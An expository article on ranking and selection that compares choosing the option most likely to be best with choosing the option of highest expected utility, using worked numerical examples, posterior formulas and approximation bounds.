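# Choosing the option most likely to be best: probability of correct selection compared with expected utility

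## The choice problem and the two goals

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics and simulation that studies how to find the best of several options using only noisy measurements of how good each one is. An engineer faces this problem when comparing simulated factory layouts, as does a medical researcher when comparing treatments on a limited number of patients. In machine learning, the problem is called best-arm identification. The decision-maker can aim to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, or the option most likely to be the best. These two goals often favor the same option. When they favor different options, the choice of goal can affect which option is chosen, what the decision-maker measures before choosing, and when the measuring stops.

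Probability of correct selection was the first of the two goals to be studied in this field. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) traces the subject to farm and clinical trials, where statisticians commonly tested whether several grains had the same mean yield or several drugs the same mean effect. A researcher who rejected equality still did not know which grain or drug was best. Paulson raised that question in 1949. In 1954 Bechhofer turned it into a problem of experimental design, in which the researcher chooses a desired probability of a correct ranking, specifies certain differences between the means, and calculates how many observations are needed. Expected utility came from decision theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) applied utility and subjective probability to sampling problems, with chapters on opportunity loss, the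 value of information and selecting the best of several processes.

### Options, samples and beliefs

*Lookahead and Hybrid Sample Allocation Procedures for Multiple Attribute Selection Decisions* (Herrmann and Mehta, 2020) describes a real case in which the US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office was evaluating 576 designs of radiation detection systems for American airports. The value of a design depended on several attributes, including its ability to detect eleven types of radiological or nuclear material, so there were 6,336 pairs of design and material. With limited resources for testing, the office had to decide how many times to test each design on each material, and then choose a system.

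Formally, each option has a true magnitude on each attribute. A value function combines these magnitudes into one number, and a utility function adjusts that number for the decision-maker's attitude to risk. The result is option i's true utility, uᵢ, which is fixed but unknown to the decision-maker.

What the decision-maker can get is samples. In Herrmann and Mehta's set-up one sample measures one attribute of one option, and the reading equals the true magnitude plus a random error. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible magnitudes, and revises it after each reading by Bayes' rule. If the reading is w, the new probability of a magnitude x is

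p_new(x) = p_old(x) · e(w − x) / Σ p_old(y) · e(w − y),

where e(·) is the probability of an error of a given size and the sum runs over every possible magnitude y. Magnitudes that would have made the reading likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

Suppose, for example, that a score can be any whole number from 1 to 15 and that all fifteen are equally likely under the prior. One of the error distributions in Herrmann and Mehta's simulations gives probability 0.307 to an exact reading and, in each direction, 0.211 to an error of one point, 0.116 to an error of two and 0.020 to an error of three. After a first reading of 9, the probability that the true score is 9 is 0.307, and the probabilities of 8 and 10 are 0.211 each. If a second reading is 10, the probabilities become about 0.35 each for 9 and 10, about 0.13 each for 8 and 11, little more than 0.01 each for 7 and 12, and zero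 for all other scores.

The probabilities for an option's attributes yield probabilities for its utility. The posterior consists of the utility probabilities for all the options together, given every sample so far. When sampling ends, the decision-maker chooses one option, and only the quality of that choice matters. Hong and colleagues explain that in the classic multi-armed bandit problem, by contrast, the decision-maker also cares about the rewards received during sampling.

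### Two goals, two losses

Write u* for the highest true utility among the options and A* for the set of options that have it. The set usually has one member, but ties are possible, and then any member is a correct choice. If b is the option that the decision-maker finally chooses, the two goals are:

- maximise E[u_b], the expected true utility of the chosen option;
- maximise P(b ∈ A*), the probability that the chosen option is among the truly best.

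The second quantity is the probability of correct selection, or PCS. One minus it is the probability of incorrect selection, PICS.

Each goal has a twin in terms of loss. The opportunity cost of a choice is u* − u_b, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best. Its average is the expected opportunity cost, or EOC, which the machine-learning literature calls simple regret. Given the data,

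EOC = E[u* | data] − E[u_b | data].

The first term on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest EOC always has the largest expected utility. The equivalence also holds when planning samples. Before any data arrive, the prior alone determines the expected value of u*, so a sampling plan can change only how close the eventual choice comes to u*.

The second goal corresponds to the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a choice in A* and 1 for any other. Its expected value is the probability of a wrong choice, so minimising it maximises PCS. An option slightly worse than the best and one much worse both incur a loss of 1.

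In *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control*, Peng, Chong and colleagues (2017) formulate the whole sequence of sampling and choosing as a single control problem with a reward at the end. Only the reward differs between the two goals. For the probability of correct selection (PCS), it is 1 if the chosen option is the best and 0 otherwise. For expected opportunity cost (EOC), it is the chosen option's mean minus the best option's mean. They also prove that, when successive rounds of sampling are independent, the posterior depends only on the observations, whatever policy decided which ones to collect. Two people with the same prior and the same data therefore hold the same beliefs, even if one cares about EOC and the other about PCS, and any disagreement between them comes from the reward.

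### A table on which the goals disagree

Suppose that after sampling, three states of the world remain possible, with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The true utilities of options A, B and C depend on which state is actual.

| Option | State 1 (0.45) | State 2 (0.30) | State 3 (0.25) | Expected utility | Probability of being best | EOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.25 | 6 |
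| B | 70 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 0.45 | 7 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 40 | 52 | 0.30 | 14 |

The expected utility of B is 0.45 × 70 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 59. B has the highest utility in state 1, C in state 2 and A in state 3, so their probabilities of being best are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 respectively. An option's EOC is its probability-weighted average shortfall from the highest utility in each state. A falls short by 10, 5 and 0, so its EOC is 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 5 = 6.

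A decision-maker who wants the highest expected utility picks A, while one who wants the highest probability of choosing the best option picks B. Choosing B over A raises PCS by 20 percentage points but lowers expected utility by one unit. A is the least likely to be best, but it has the highest expected utility because its utility is never far below the best option's. C is more likely than A to be best but has by far the lowest expected utility.

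The EOC of 6 is also the value of perfect information. Someone who could learn the state before choosing would get 70, 65 or 60, depending on the state, for an average of 66. Someone who has to choose now and takes A gets an average of 60. The difference of 6 is the most that further samples could be worth to a decision-maker with the first goal. For a decision-maker with the second goal, learning the state would raise the probability of a correct choice from 0.45 to 1.

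Success on one goal gives only limited assurance on the other. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, study a relaxed version of PCS called the probability of good selection (PGS), which is the probability that the chosen option is within a stated margin of the best. They note that PGS is at least 1 − EOC/margin, a bound they describe as quite loose. With an EOC of 6 and a margin of 12, the bound gives A a PGS of at least one half, but the true figure is 1 because A is never more than 10 short of the best. In the other direction, a high PCS limits the EOC only if something limits the size of a mistake. With a 1% chance of error, the EOC is at most 0.1 when the worst shortfall is 10, but can be as high as 100 when the worst shortfall is 10,000.

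### Bayesian and frequentist PCS

The phrase "probability of correct selection" has two meanings in this literature, and they can give very different numbers for the same experiment. Branke, Chick and Schmidt, in *Selecting a Selection Procedure* (2007), set them side by side:

- frequentist PCS = P(u_b = u* | the true utilities);
- Bayesian PCS = P(u_b = u* | the data).

The frequentist probability of correct selection is the share of correct choices a procedure would make over many runs on the same problem, where the true utilities stay fixed and the samples vary. The Bayesian version is the posterior probability that the option chosen from the observed data is the best. Here the data and the choice are fixed, while the true utilities are uncertain. Expected opportunity cost (EOC) can likewise be an average over repeated runs or over the posterior.

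Take two options with true utilities of 60 and 59, and 50 samples of each with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the two sample means has a standard error of 2. A decision-maker who chooses the higher sample mean picks the better option in about 69% of runs, so the frequentist PCS is 0.69. The other 31% of runs each lose 1 unit of utility, so the frequentist EOC is 0.31. Suppose one run gives sample means of 61 and 58. With a prior that favours neither option, the posterior probability that the first is better is about 0.93. Another run might give 59.5 and 60, and the decision-maker would then choose the wrong option with a Bayesian PCS of about 0.60. These figures are compatible because 0.69 describes how the procedure performs over repeated runs on this problem, while 0.93 and 0.60 describe what a person should believe after seeing the data from one run.

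Only the Bayesian figure is available to the decision-maker. Eckman and Henderson (2022) point out in *Posterior-Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Ranking-and-Selection Procedures* that the Bayesian criteria are functions of the observed data, so a procedure can calculate them as it runs. The frequentist PCS depends on the true utilities, which the decision-maker is still trying to learn. A frequentist designer therefore has to guarantee a minimum PCS for a whole class of possible true utilities, and no finite number of samples can guarantee a high PCS when the best two options may be arbitrarily close. To avoid this problem, Bechhofer limited the guarantee to cases where the best option leads by at least a chosen margin, the "indifference zone". Eckman and Henderson (2018) add that a guarantee about repeated runs may mean little to someone who will run the procedure once.

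If the true utilities are drawn from the prior, the frequentist PCS averaged over the prior equals the Bayesian PCS averaged over the data that the procedure might produce. In simulation studies, the experimenter sets the true utilities and so can count how often a procedure chooses the best option. Herrmann and Mehta ran each of their procedures ten times on each of twenty invented problems, and recorded how many of the 200 final choices were best and how far the choices fell short on average.

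### The three rules of a procedure

Every procedure for this problem has three parts. In the terms of *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026), the allocation rule determines what to sample next, the stopping rule determines when to stop sampling, and the selection rule determines which option to choose based on the data. For the airport detectors, the allocation rule would determine which design and material to test next, and the stopping rule could simply be to stop when the test budget runs out.

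The goal can affect all three. Under the first goal, the selection rule chooses the option with the highest posterior expected utility, and under the second, the option with the highest posterior probability of being best. The table above shows that the goal can also affect the allocation rule. Suppose the decision-maker can run one more test before choosing, to learn either whether state 1 holds or whether state 2 holds. The state 1 test would raise the expected utility of the final choice from 60 to 64.5, and the state 2 test would raise it only to 63.5, so a decision-maker with the first goal prefers the state 1 test. Either test would raise the PCS from 0.45 to 0.75, so a decision-maker with the second goal has no reason to prefer one to the other.

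A procedure can use one goal to allocate samples and another to decide when to stop. Branke and colleagues test Bayesian procedures that allocate samples to reduce either the expected 0-1 loss or the expected opportunity cost (EOC). Either kind can use a stopping rule based on the probability of good selection (PGS) or on EOC, and all of them select the option with the highest sample mean.

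## Computing the probability that each option is best

An option's probability of being best depends on the decision-maker's beliefs about every option, because even an excellent option may have a better rival, whereas its expected utility depends only on beliefs about that option. The calculation therefore starts with a probability distribution for each option's utility and then compares the options.

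### Discrete beliefs

Herrmann and Mehta work with attributes that can take only a limited number of values, so every step is a sum. Suppose that option A has two attributes and that its utility is the total of their scores. The first score is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, while the second is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If beliefs about the two scores are independent, the probability of any pair of scores is the product of their separate probabilities. A utility of 3 can come from a 1 and then a 2, with probability 0.2, or from a 2 and then a 1, with probability 0.3, so its total probability is 0.5. The same steps give 0.2 for a utility of 2 and 0.3 for a utility of 4.

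In general, write Zᵢ for the uncertain utility of option i, and pᵢ(z) for the probability that it equals z, which is the total probability of all the combinations of attribute values that produce z. If beliefs about different options are also independent, and no two options can tie, the probability that option i is best is

Pᵢ = Σ pᵢ(z) · ∏ P(Z_h ≤ z),

where the sum runs over every possible utility z and the product over every rival h. Each term is the chance that option i sits at level z while every rival sits no higher.

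Suppose options A, B and C have independent utilities. A's is 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, B's is 2.5 or 3.5 with equal probability, and C's is 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 4.5 with probability 0.2. At a utility of 2, A cannot be best, because B is always higher. At 3, A is best if B is at 2.5 and C is at 1.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. At 4, A is always higher than B and is best if C is at 1.5, which contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that A is best is therefore 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.36 for B and 0.20 for C.

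Listing the combinations is most of the work. With fifteen possible scores per attribute, as in Herrmann and Mehta's simulations, an option with three attributes has 3,375 combinations and an option with four has 50,625.

### Ties

Discrete utilities can tie, and then the formula needs a rule. Herrmann and Mehta number the options and use

Pᵢ = Σ pᵢ(z) · ∏_{h<i} P(Z_h < z) · ∏_{h>i} P(Z_h ≤ z).

Option i counts as best only if it strictly beats every lower-numbered rival and at least equals every higher-numbered one. The lower-numbered option therefore wins every tie, and the probabilities add up to 1. Under the stated goal, however, any option tied for best is a correct choice.

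The difference can change the choice. Suppose that option 1 is worth 1 with probability 0.50, that option 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.55, that each is otherwise worth 0, and that the two are independent. The tie-breaking formula counts ties as wins for option 1, so option 1 loses only if it is worth 0 and option 2 is worth 1. The formula therefore assigns option 1 a probability of 1 − 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.725 and option 2 the remaining 0.275. But option 2 is among the best unless it is worth 0 and option 1 is worth 1, so its true probability of being among the best is 1 − 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.775, compared with 0.725 for option 1. A decision-maker who follows the formula picks option 1, although option 2 is more likely to be among the best and has a higher expected utility. Swapping the two labels would reverse the choice, even though the evidence would be the same.

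Using "≤" for every rival, as in the simpler formula above, fixes this. The resulting probabilities can add up to more than 1, because a tie for best counts for every tied option. Here they add up to 1.5, since the two options tie half the time.

Such ties also occur outside invented examples. One of Herrmann and Mehta's value functions weights three attributes in the ratio 1:2:3, so the 3,375 combinations of scores produce only 85 different values. With twelve options, two or more will often have the same value while the decision-maker is still very uncertain about their scores.

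### Normal and beta posteriors

When utilities are continuous, the probability of an exact tie is normally zero. Chick (1997) gives the general definition for this case in *Selecting the Best System*. The probability that option i is best is the integral of the joint posterior for all the utilities over the region where option i's utility is at least as high as every other. With k options, the integral is k-dimensional. Eckman and Henderson (2022) put the practical limit for direct numerical integration at about 25 options.

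Independence makes the problem far easier. Fix option i's utility at some value w. The chance that all the rivals lie below w is then a simple product, and averaging that product over w leaves an integral in one dimension:

Pᵢ = ∫ fᵢ(w) · ∏ Fⱼ(w) dw.

Here fᵢ is the posterior density of option i's utility, and Fⱼ(w) is the posterior probability that rival j's utility is at most w. This is the discrete formula with an integral in place of the sum.

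For normal posteriors with means μ and standard deviations ρ, Fⱼ(w) is Φ((w − μⱼ)/ρⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the decision-maker starts with a flat prior and knows the standard deviation σ of a single sample, μ is the sample mean and ρ is σ/√n after n samples. A decision-maker who must also estimate σ has a Student t posterior, which has heavier tails. With only two options, the integral reduces to

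P₁ = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(ρ₁² + ρ₂²)).

Suppose three options have sample means of 61, 58 and 58, each from 50 samples with a standard deviation of 10. The probability that the first option is better than the second is 0.933, and the same is true for the third. The probability that it is better than both is 0.885.

Some samples record only success or failure, such as whether a patient responded to a treatment. The usual prior for a success rate is a beta(a, b) distribution. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is beta(a + s, b + f). The same one-dimensional integral applies, with beta densities in place of normal ones.

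For two treatments, the integral sometimes has an exact solution. Cook (2005), in *Exact Calculation of Beta Inequalities*, shows that a beta(a, b) rate exceeds an independent beta(c, 1) rate with probability B(a + c, b)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. Suppose both treatments start with a uniform prior, beta(1, 1), and treatment X succeeds with three of four patients while treatment Y succeeds with two of two. The posteriors are beta(4, 2) and beta(3, 1), and X is better with probability B(7, 2)/B(4, 2) = 0.36. Cook also gives recurrences for updating this probability when one count rises by 1. If Y fails with its next patient, the probability that X is better rises from 0.36 to 0.60.

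### Counting simulated draws

Simulation works for any posterior that a computer can sample from. Each draw gives every option a possible true utility, and the computer records which option has the highest. After N draws, the fraction in which an option came out highest estimates its probability P of being best, with a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/N). For the leading option in the three-option example, 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.003.

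The draws must be of true utilities, not of individual samples. Chick gives the example of one system that always outputs 10 and another that outputs 9 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. The first system has the higher output in 90% of single-output comparisons, but the second has the higher mean, 10.1. If utility is the mean output, the second system is certainly better.

Simulation needs many draws when options have nearly equal probabilities of being best, or when there are very many options. Distinguishing probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 by three standard errors takes about 55,000 draws. With 1,000 options, a typical probability is around 0.001, and 10,000 draws estimate it with a standard error of about 0.0003, nearly a third of its size. In *LITE*, Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) face this problem in screening large sets of molecules for drug discovery. They point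 out that simulation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, while the probabilities shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of options.

Their first remedy is to reuse one product for every option when evaluating the one-dimensional integrals. At each value w on a grid, the computer multiplies Fⱼ(w) over all the options once. Dividing that product by Fᵢ(w) gives the product over option i's rivals, so computing the probabilities for all the options takes about as much computation as computing one.

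A faster approximation removes the integral altogether. It replaces the unknown highest utility with a fixed threshold κ and estimates each option's probability of being best as its probability of exceeding κ:

qᵢ = Φ((μᵢ − κ)/ρᵢ).

The computer searches for the κ that makes these probabilities add up to 1. The approximation relies on the highest of many utilities being fairly predictable, so it can be crude with few options. For the three options above, it gives a κ of about 59.8 and a probability of 0.80 for the leader, but the correct probability is 0.885. Menet and colleagues also offer a slower version that was usually more accurate in their experiments.

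With k options and a tolerated error of order 1/k, the number of operations grows roughly as k⁴ for simulation from a correlated normal posterior, slightly faster than k² for the shared grid, and as k log k for the threshold method. The shared grid and the threshold method treat the options as independent, so they are biased when beliefs about the options are correlated.

### Cheap bounds

Many procedures avoid both integration and simulation by comparing the options in pairs. One shortcut multiplies the pairwise probabilities:

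Pᵢ ≥ ∏ P(uᵢ ≥ uⱼ).

The product is not exact even when the options are independent, because every comparison involves the same option i. If i's true utility is higher than expected, i is more likely to beat each of its rivals. The comparisons are therefore positively correlated, and for normal posteriors Slepian's inequality implies that the product is a lower bound on the true probability. Eckman and Henderson prove that the bound also holds for Student posteriors when i is the option with the highest posterior mean.

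The other shortcut adds up the chances of losing:

Pᵢ ≥ 1 − Σ P(uⱼ > uᵢ).

This is the Bonferroni bound. It counts twice any case in which two rivals both beat option i, so it overstates the chance of a loss. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the posterior or about independence.

For the three options with means of 61, 58 and 58, the exact probability is 0.885, the product is 0.871 and the Bonferroni bound is 0.866, so either bound is accurate enough. If ten options have identical posteriors, however, each has a 0.1 probability of being best and a 0.5 probability of beating any particular rival. The product is then 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, and the Bonferroni bound is −3.5. Eckman and Henderson find the same pattern when one option leads a group of equal rivals. Both bounds loosen as the number of options grows, the Bonferroni bound more so, but they nearly coincide when the exact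 probability is 0.99.

The bounds are therefore most accurate when one option is clearly ahead, which is why procedures often base their stopping rules on them. They are unreliable for judging which of several weak contenders is most likely to be best.

### Correlated beliefs

The one-dimensional integral and the product bound both fail when beliefs about the options are correlated. In the table in the first section, each of the three states determines the utilities of A, B and C together, and their probabilities of being best are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. If the options were treated as independent, with each option's own probabilities unchanged, B would still be best with probability 0.45, because its utility of 70 is higher than any utility A or C can have. A would be best whenever B is at 50 and C is not at 65, which has probability 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385, and C would be best with the remaining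 probability of 0.165. A would then be more likely than C to be best, reversing their original order. Their expected utilities would stay at 60 and 52, because an option's expected utility does not depend on how its utility varies with the others'.

Correlation often arises by design. An engineer may test simulated systems under the same random conditions, such as the same sequence of customer arrivals, so that luck affects them all alike. The variance of the difference between two utilities is

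Var(uᵢ) + Var(uⱼ) − 2 Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ),

so a high covariance makes a small difference easier to detect.

Chick compares one fast automated bank teller with two tellers that each work at half the speed, aiming for a short average wait. After 100 simulated runs of each system with independent customers, the posterior probability that two tellers are better was 0.71. With the same customers in both simulations, it was practically 1. In the second experiment, the posterior variances were 0.0891 and 0.0860 and the covariance was 0.0872, so the variance of the difference was about 0.0007. Ignoring the covariance would give a variance of 0.175 and a probability of about 0.83 from the same data.

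Görder and Kolonko (2014), in *Ranking and Selection*, extend this approach to procedures that test some options under more of the shared conditions than others. They approximate the joint posterior, include the covariance in each pairwise comparison, and combine the comparisons with the Bonferroni bound, which remains valid under correlation. In experiments with 20 options, their procedure needed fewer samples to reach a 95% probability of correct selection when it used the joint posterior than when it used a separate posterior for each option. The general solution for correlated beliefs, which doesn't use the pairwise bound, is to draw all the utilities together from the joint posterior many times and count how often each option has the highest utility.

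### Unequal samples and the prior

The option with the highest sample mean is not always the most likely to be best, and the prior is one reason. Berger and Deely (1988), in *A Bayesian Approach to Ranking and Selection of Related Means*, illustrate this with baseball batting averages (hits divided by official attempts, called at bats). Among players with at least 150 at bats in 1984, they took the one with the highest average on each National League team and calculated each one's probability of being the best true hitter. Player 1 had a higher observed average than Player 2, but Player 2's average had a much smaller variance, and they found that Player 2 was more likely to be the best.

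Their prior was exchangeable, meaning that it treated all the players alike before the data came in. Under such a prior, an unusually high average is partly a sign of skill and partly a sign of luck, and a short record leaves more room for luck. In Chick's normal model, the posterior mean is

(n₀m₀ + n·x̄) / (n₀ + n),

where x̄ is the mean of n samples, m₀ is the prior mean and n₀ is the number of samples that the prior is worth. The same formula holds for success rates with a beta prior. It pulls every observed average towards m₀, and pulls hardest when n is small. Statisticians call this shrinkage. An extreme case in the University of Chicago's *Stats Bootcamp Day 7* (2022) is Jeff Banister, who had one hit in one at bat and so a perfect average. If the prior mean is 0.270 and the prior is worth 300 at bats, his posterior mean is 0.272.

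The same prior can reverse the order of two good hitters. Suppose one bats 0.340 over 150 at bats and the other bats 0.330 over 600. The first record gets a weight of one third against the prior, so the posterior mean is 0.293. The second gets a weight of two thirds, for a posterior mean of 0.310. The player with the lower observed average then has a probability of about 0.74 of being the better hitter. With a uniform prior on each player's true average, there is almost no shrinkage, and the player with the higher observed average has a probability of about 0.61 of being better.

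In the example, the player with the lower observed average has both the higher expected utility and the higher probability of being best, so both goals lead to the same choice. An option with a short record also has a wider posterior, which can raise its probability of being best when it has many rivals, even if its mean is not the highest. This effect counteracts shrinkage, so which option is most likely to be best depends on the prior, the sample sizes and the number of options.

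Berger and Deely used a hierarchical model, in which the prior's centre and spread are uncertain and every player's record helps to determine them. Given any centre and spread, the players are independent and the one-dimensional integral applies, so the full calculation needs only a few more dimensions, however many options there are. Berger and Deely also computed the posterior probability that all the means are equal, and their probabilities of being best assume that the means are not all equal.

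In *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity*, Gupta and Miescke prove a related result that needs no prior. For three or more normal populations with a shared known variance, choosing the population with the highest sample mean is minimax under 0-1 loss (no other rule has a lower worst-case risk) if and only if all the sample sizes are equal.

### The cost of computing each goal

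Herrmann and Mehta timed their procedures under both goals on one personal computer, using 180 samples per run. Some runs first spread a number of samples evenly over all the options and attributes. For each remaining sample, the computer worked through every reading that each possible measurement might give and chose the measurement with the best expected result. The table gives the average time per run in seconds, as a range over four combinations of value and utility functions.

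| Samples spread evenly first | Expected utility, 12 options with 3 attributes | Probability of being best, 12 options with 3 attributes | Expected utility, 9 options with 4 attributes | Probability of being best, 9 options with 4 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77–88 | 154–323 | 737–837 | 1,405–1,576 |
| 36 | 13–14 | 64–183 | 73–78 | 313–533 |
| 108 | 3.1 | 26–77 | 10–11 | 119–211 |
| 144 | 1.3 | 12–37 | 4 | 57–101 |
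| 180 | 0.1 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4–2.0 |

When the computer planned every sample, using the probability of being best as the goal took about two to four times as long as using expected utility. When it planned only the last 36 samples, the ratio was between 9 and 29. A hypothetical reading changes the expected utility of only one option, so the computer can compare the new figure with those it already has. But the same reading changes every option's probability of being best, so the computer must recalculate them all. Early in a run, both goals also require listing attribute combinations, which takes a long time. The listing gets faster as samples rule out possible scores, which probably explains why the ratio is larger when only the last 36 samples are planned. The bottom row involves no planning, so its times cover little more than updating beliefs and evaluating the options.

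With normal posteriors, choosing by expected utility means picking the option with the highest posterior mean, which requires no integral. Choosing by the probability of being best may require an integral for each of several options, although Eckman and Henderson show how to rule some out. If the noise variances are known, an option with both a lower posterior mean and a lower posterior variance than another option cannot be the most likely to be best.

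The probability of being best becomes the easier quantity to compute when the decision-maker wants to know how good the choice is. For 1,000 options with known noise variances, Eckman and Henderson needed an average of 0.03 seconds on a computing cluster to find the leader's probability of being best, and 5.5 seconds by their faster method to find its expected opportunity cost (EOC). The EOC depends on the size of every possible shortfall, so it requires either a separate integral for each option or one two-dimensional integral. Branke and colleagues use an upper bound that takes less computation, which adds up the expected loss against each rival separately. That sum can be far too high. For ten options with identical normal posteriors, the sum is 5.1 posterior standard deviations, while the true EOC is 1.5.

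## When the two goals select different options

Suppose sampling is over and two decision-makers with the same posterior each choose an option, one to maximize the probability of selecting the best option and the other to maximize expected utility. Whether their choices differ depends on the shape of the posterior, the number of options and how the options' utilities vary together.

### Two options

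With two options, the choice under either goal depends only on the distribution of the difference in utility, D = u₁ − u₂. Maximising expected utility selects option 1 when the mean of D is positive. Maximising the probability of being best selects option 1 when D is more likely to be positive than negative, which means that its median is positive. The two goals therefore agree whenever the mean and the median of D have the same sign.

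Jointly normal posteriors always meet this condition, because D is then normal too and its mean and median coincide. The probability that option 1 is better is Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/s), where s is the standard deviation of D, so it exceeds one half exactly when μ₁ > μ₂. The value of s affects how far the probability is from one half, but not which side it falls on. Correlation between the two utilities changes only s, so it can't reverse the choice.

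Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, make this argument about medical treatments and are uneasy about the result. In their example, treatment A has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while treatment B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A's 95% interval runs from −3.42 to 4.42 and contains all of B's, and A is much more likely than B to be very bad. Yet A is better with probability 0.59. They conclude that ranks alone hide too much. But the example also means that, with two options and normal posteriors, no difference in uncertainty can make the two goals select different options.

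### Unequal uncertainty

Adding a third option is enough to make the two goals select different options. Suppose that A's utility is almost certainly 0.1, while B and C have independent normal posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A has the highest expected utility and is more likely than not to beat either of the others individually. But A is best only if B and C both fall below 0.1, which has probability Φ(0.1)² = 0.54² = 0.29. B and C each have a probability of about 0.35 of being best. Choosing B over A therefore raises the probability of correct selection by about six percentage points and lowers expected utility by 0.1.

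An option whose value is certain needs a larger lead as the number of uncertain rivals grows. If it leads each of n rivals by c standard deviations, its probability of being best is Φ(c)ⁿ, and it is the most likely to be best only if this exceeds 1/(n + 1). Any lead is enough against one rival, but the lead must exceed about 0.20 standard deviations against two rivals, 0.75 against nine, and 1.69 against ninety-nine.

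Uncertainty raises some options' probability of being best and lowers that of others. An option's probability of being best is roughly its probability of exceeding the level needed to win. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* (Ades, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a treatment with a mean of 1, a larger standard deviation raises the probability of exceeding a threshold above 1 and lowers the probability of exceeding a threshold below 1. When there are many options, the level needed to win is usually above most of their means, so uncertainty makes most of them more likely to be best. An option with a mean far above the others is already above that level, so uncertainty can only make it less likely to be best.

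If the options are equally uncertain, the two goals agree again, however many options there are. Each option's utility can be written as its posterior mean plus an error, where the errors are independent and have the same distribution, which need not be normal. Suppose option 1 has a higher mean than option 2. If a set of errors makes option 2 best, swapping the errors of options 1 and 2 makes option 1 best, because option 1 then has the error that made option 2 best and a higher mean. The swapped errors are just as likely as the original ones, so option 1 is at least as likely as option 2 to be best.

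Peng and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that, for normal samples and normal priors, picking the option with the highest posterior mean does not generally maximise PCS unless the variances are equal. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the option with the highest sample mean is in the limit the best choice for EOC, and they credit the matching result for PCS to the same 2016 work. The two goals agree in the limit because an optimal allocation rule keeps sampling every option, so each posterior narrows around the true utility and the truly best option becomes the right choice for both.

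The theorem does not establish how soon this happens, because that depends on the size of the gaps between the options relative to the remaining uncertainty. In the example, suppose that further sampling halved the standard deviations of B and C but left their means at 0. A's lead would then be 0.2 standard deviations, and its probability of being best would be 0.336, against 0.332 for each rival. Both goals would already select A, although nobody could be confident that A was best.

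### Skewed beliefs

The two goals can select different options even when there are only two to choose from, if the difference in their utilities is skewed. Suppose one option has a sure utility of 60 and the other is worth 70 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The uncertain option has an expected utility of 42, but it is the better one with probability 0.6. Its utility minus 60 has a median of 10 and a mean of −18. A decision-maker who maximizes PCS chooses the uncertain option, risking a loss of 60 for a likely gain of 10, because the 0-1 loss is the same whether a wrong choice loses 10 or 60.

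Ordinary data can produce less extreme skewness. Suppose a standard treatment is known to succeed with 77% of patients, and a new treatment has succeeded with both patients who have tried it. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the new treatment's success rate is beta(3, 1), which has a mean of 0.75. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.77 is 1 − 0.77³ ≈ 0.54. If utility is the success rate, the standard treatment has the higher expected utility, but the new treatment is more likely to be the better one.

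### Changes of scale and attitudes to risk

Any strictly increasing change of the utility scale, such as taking the square root of every utility, keeps the options in the same order in each possible outcome, so their probabilities of being best stay the same. Such a change can still reorder the options' expected utilities. In general, only multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding a constant is sure to preserve that order.

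A decision-maker's attitude to risk does not affect which option is most likely to be best. In Herrmann and Mehta's set-up, a decision-maker who wants to choose that option can therefore skip the utility function that adjusts for risk aversion, as long as more value always means more utility.

Suppose one option pays 50 for certain and another pays 90 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise. The average payment from the uncertain option is 58, so a risk-neutral decision-maker takes it. A risk-averse decision-maker whose utility is the square root of the payment takes the certain option, because its expected utility is 7.07, compared with 6.96 for the uncertain one. The uncertain option has a probability of 0.6 of being best under either utility function.

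The utility scale can even change separately in each state of the world without changing which option is most likely to be best. In the three-state table from the first section, A is already best in state 3. Raising its utility there from 60 to 6,000 would raise its expected utility from 60 to 1,545, but B would still be the most likely to be best, with probability 0.45. Someone with the second goal therefore needs to know only the order of the options in each state, which is often easier to judge than the size of the differences. But their choice ignores how much is at stake in each state.

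### Correlated utilities

Correlation between options can change which of them is most likely to be best, and so whether the two goals agree. Suppose again that option A is worth 0.1 and options B and C each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If B and C are independent, each is more likely than A to be best. If B and C always have the same utility, A has only one value to exceed and is best with probability 0.54. If C's utility is always the negative of B's, A is best only when both are within 0.1 of zero, which has probability 0.08, while B and C are each best with probability 0.46. The means and standard deviations are the same in all three cases, and A has the highest expected utility in each.

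When utilities are not normally distributed, correlation can make the two goals select different options even when there are only two options. Suppose option 1's utility is the roll of a fair die, and option 2's utility is one more than the same roll, except that it is 1 when the roll is 6. Both options are equally likely to take each value from 1 to 6, so each has an expected utility of 3.5, but option 2 is better with probability 5/6. Subtracting half a point from option 2's utility would lower its expected utility to 3 and leave that probability unchanged, so option 1 would have the higher expected utility while option 2 would still be more likely to be best.

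### The menu of options

In the three-state table, B is the most likely to be best, with probability 0.45. If C becomes unavailable, B is still best in state 1, but A is now best in state 2 as well as in state 3, so A's probability of being best rises from 0.25 to 0.55. Removing C, which would not have been chosen anyway, therefore switches the choice from B to A, even though the expected utilities of A and B stay the same.

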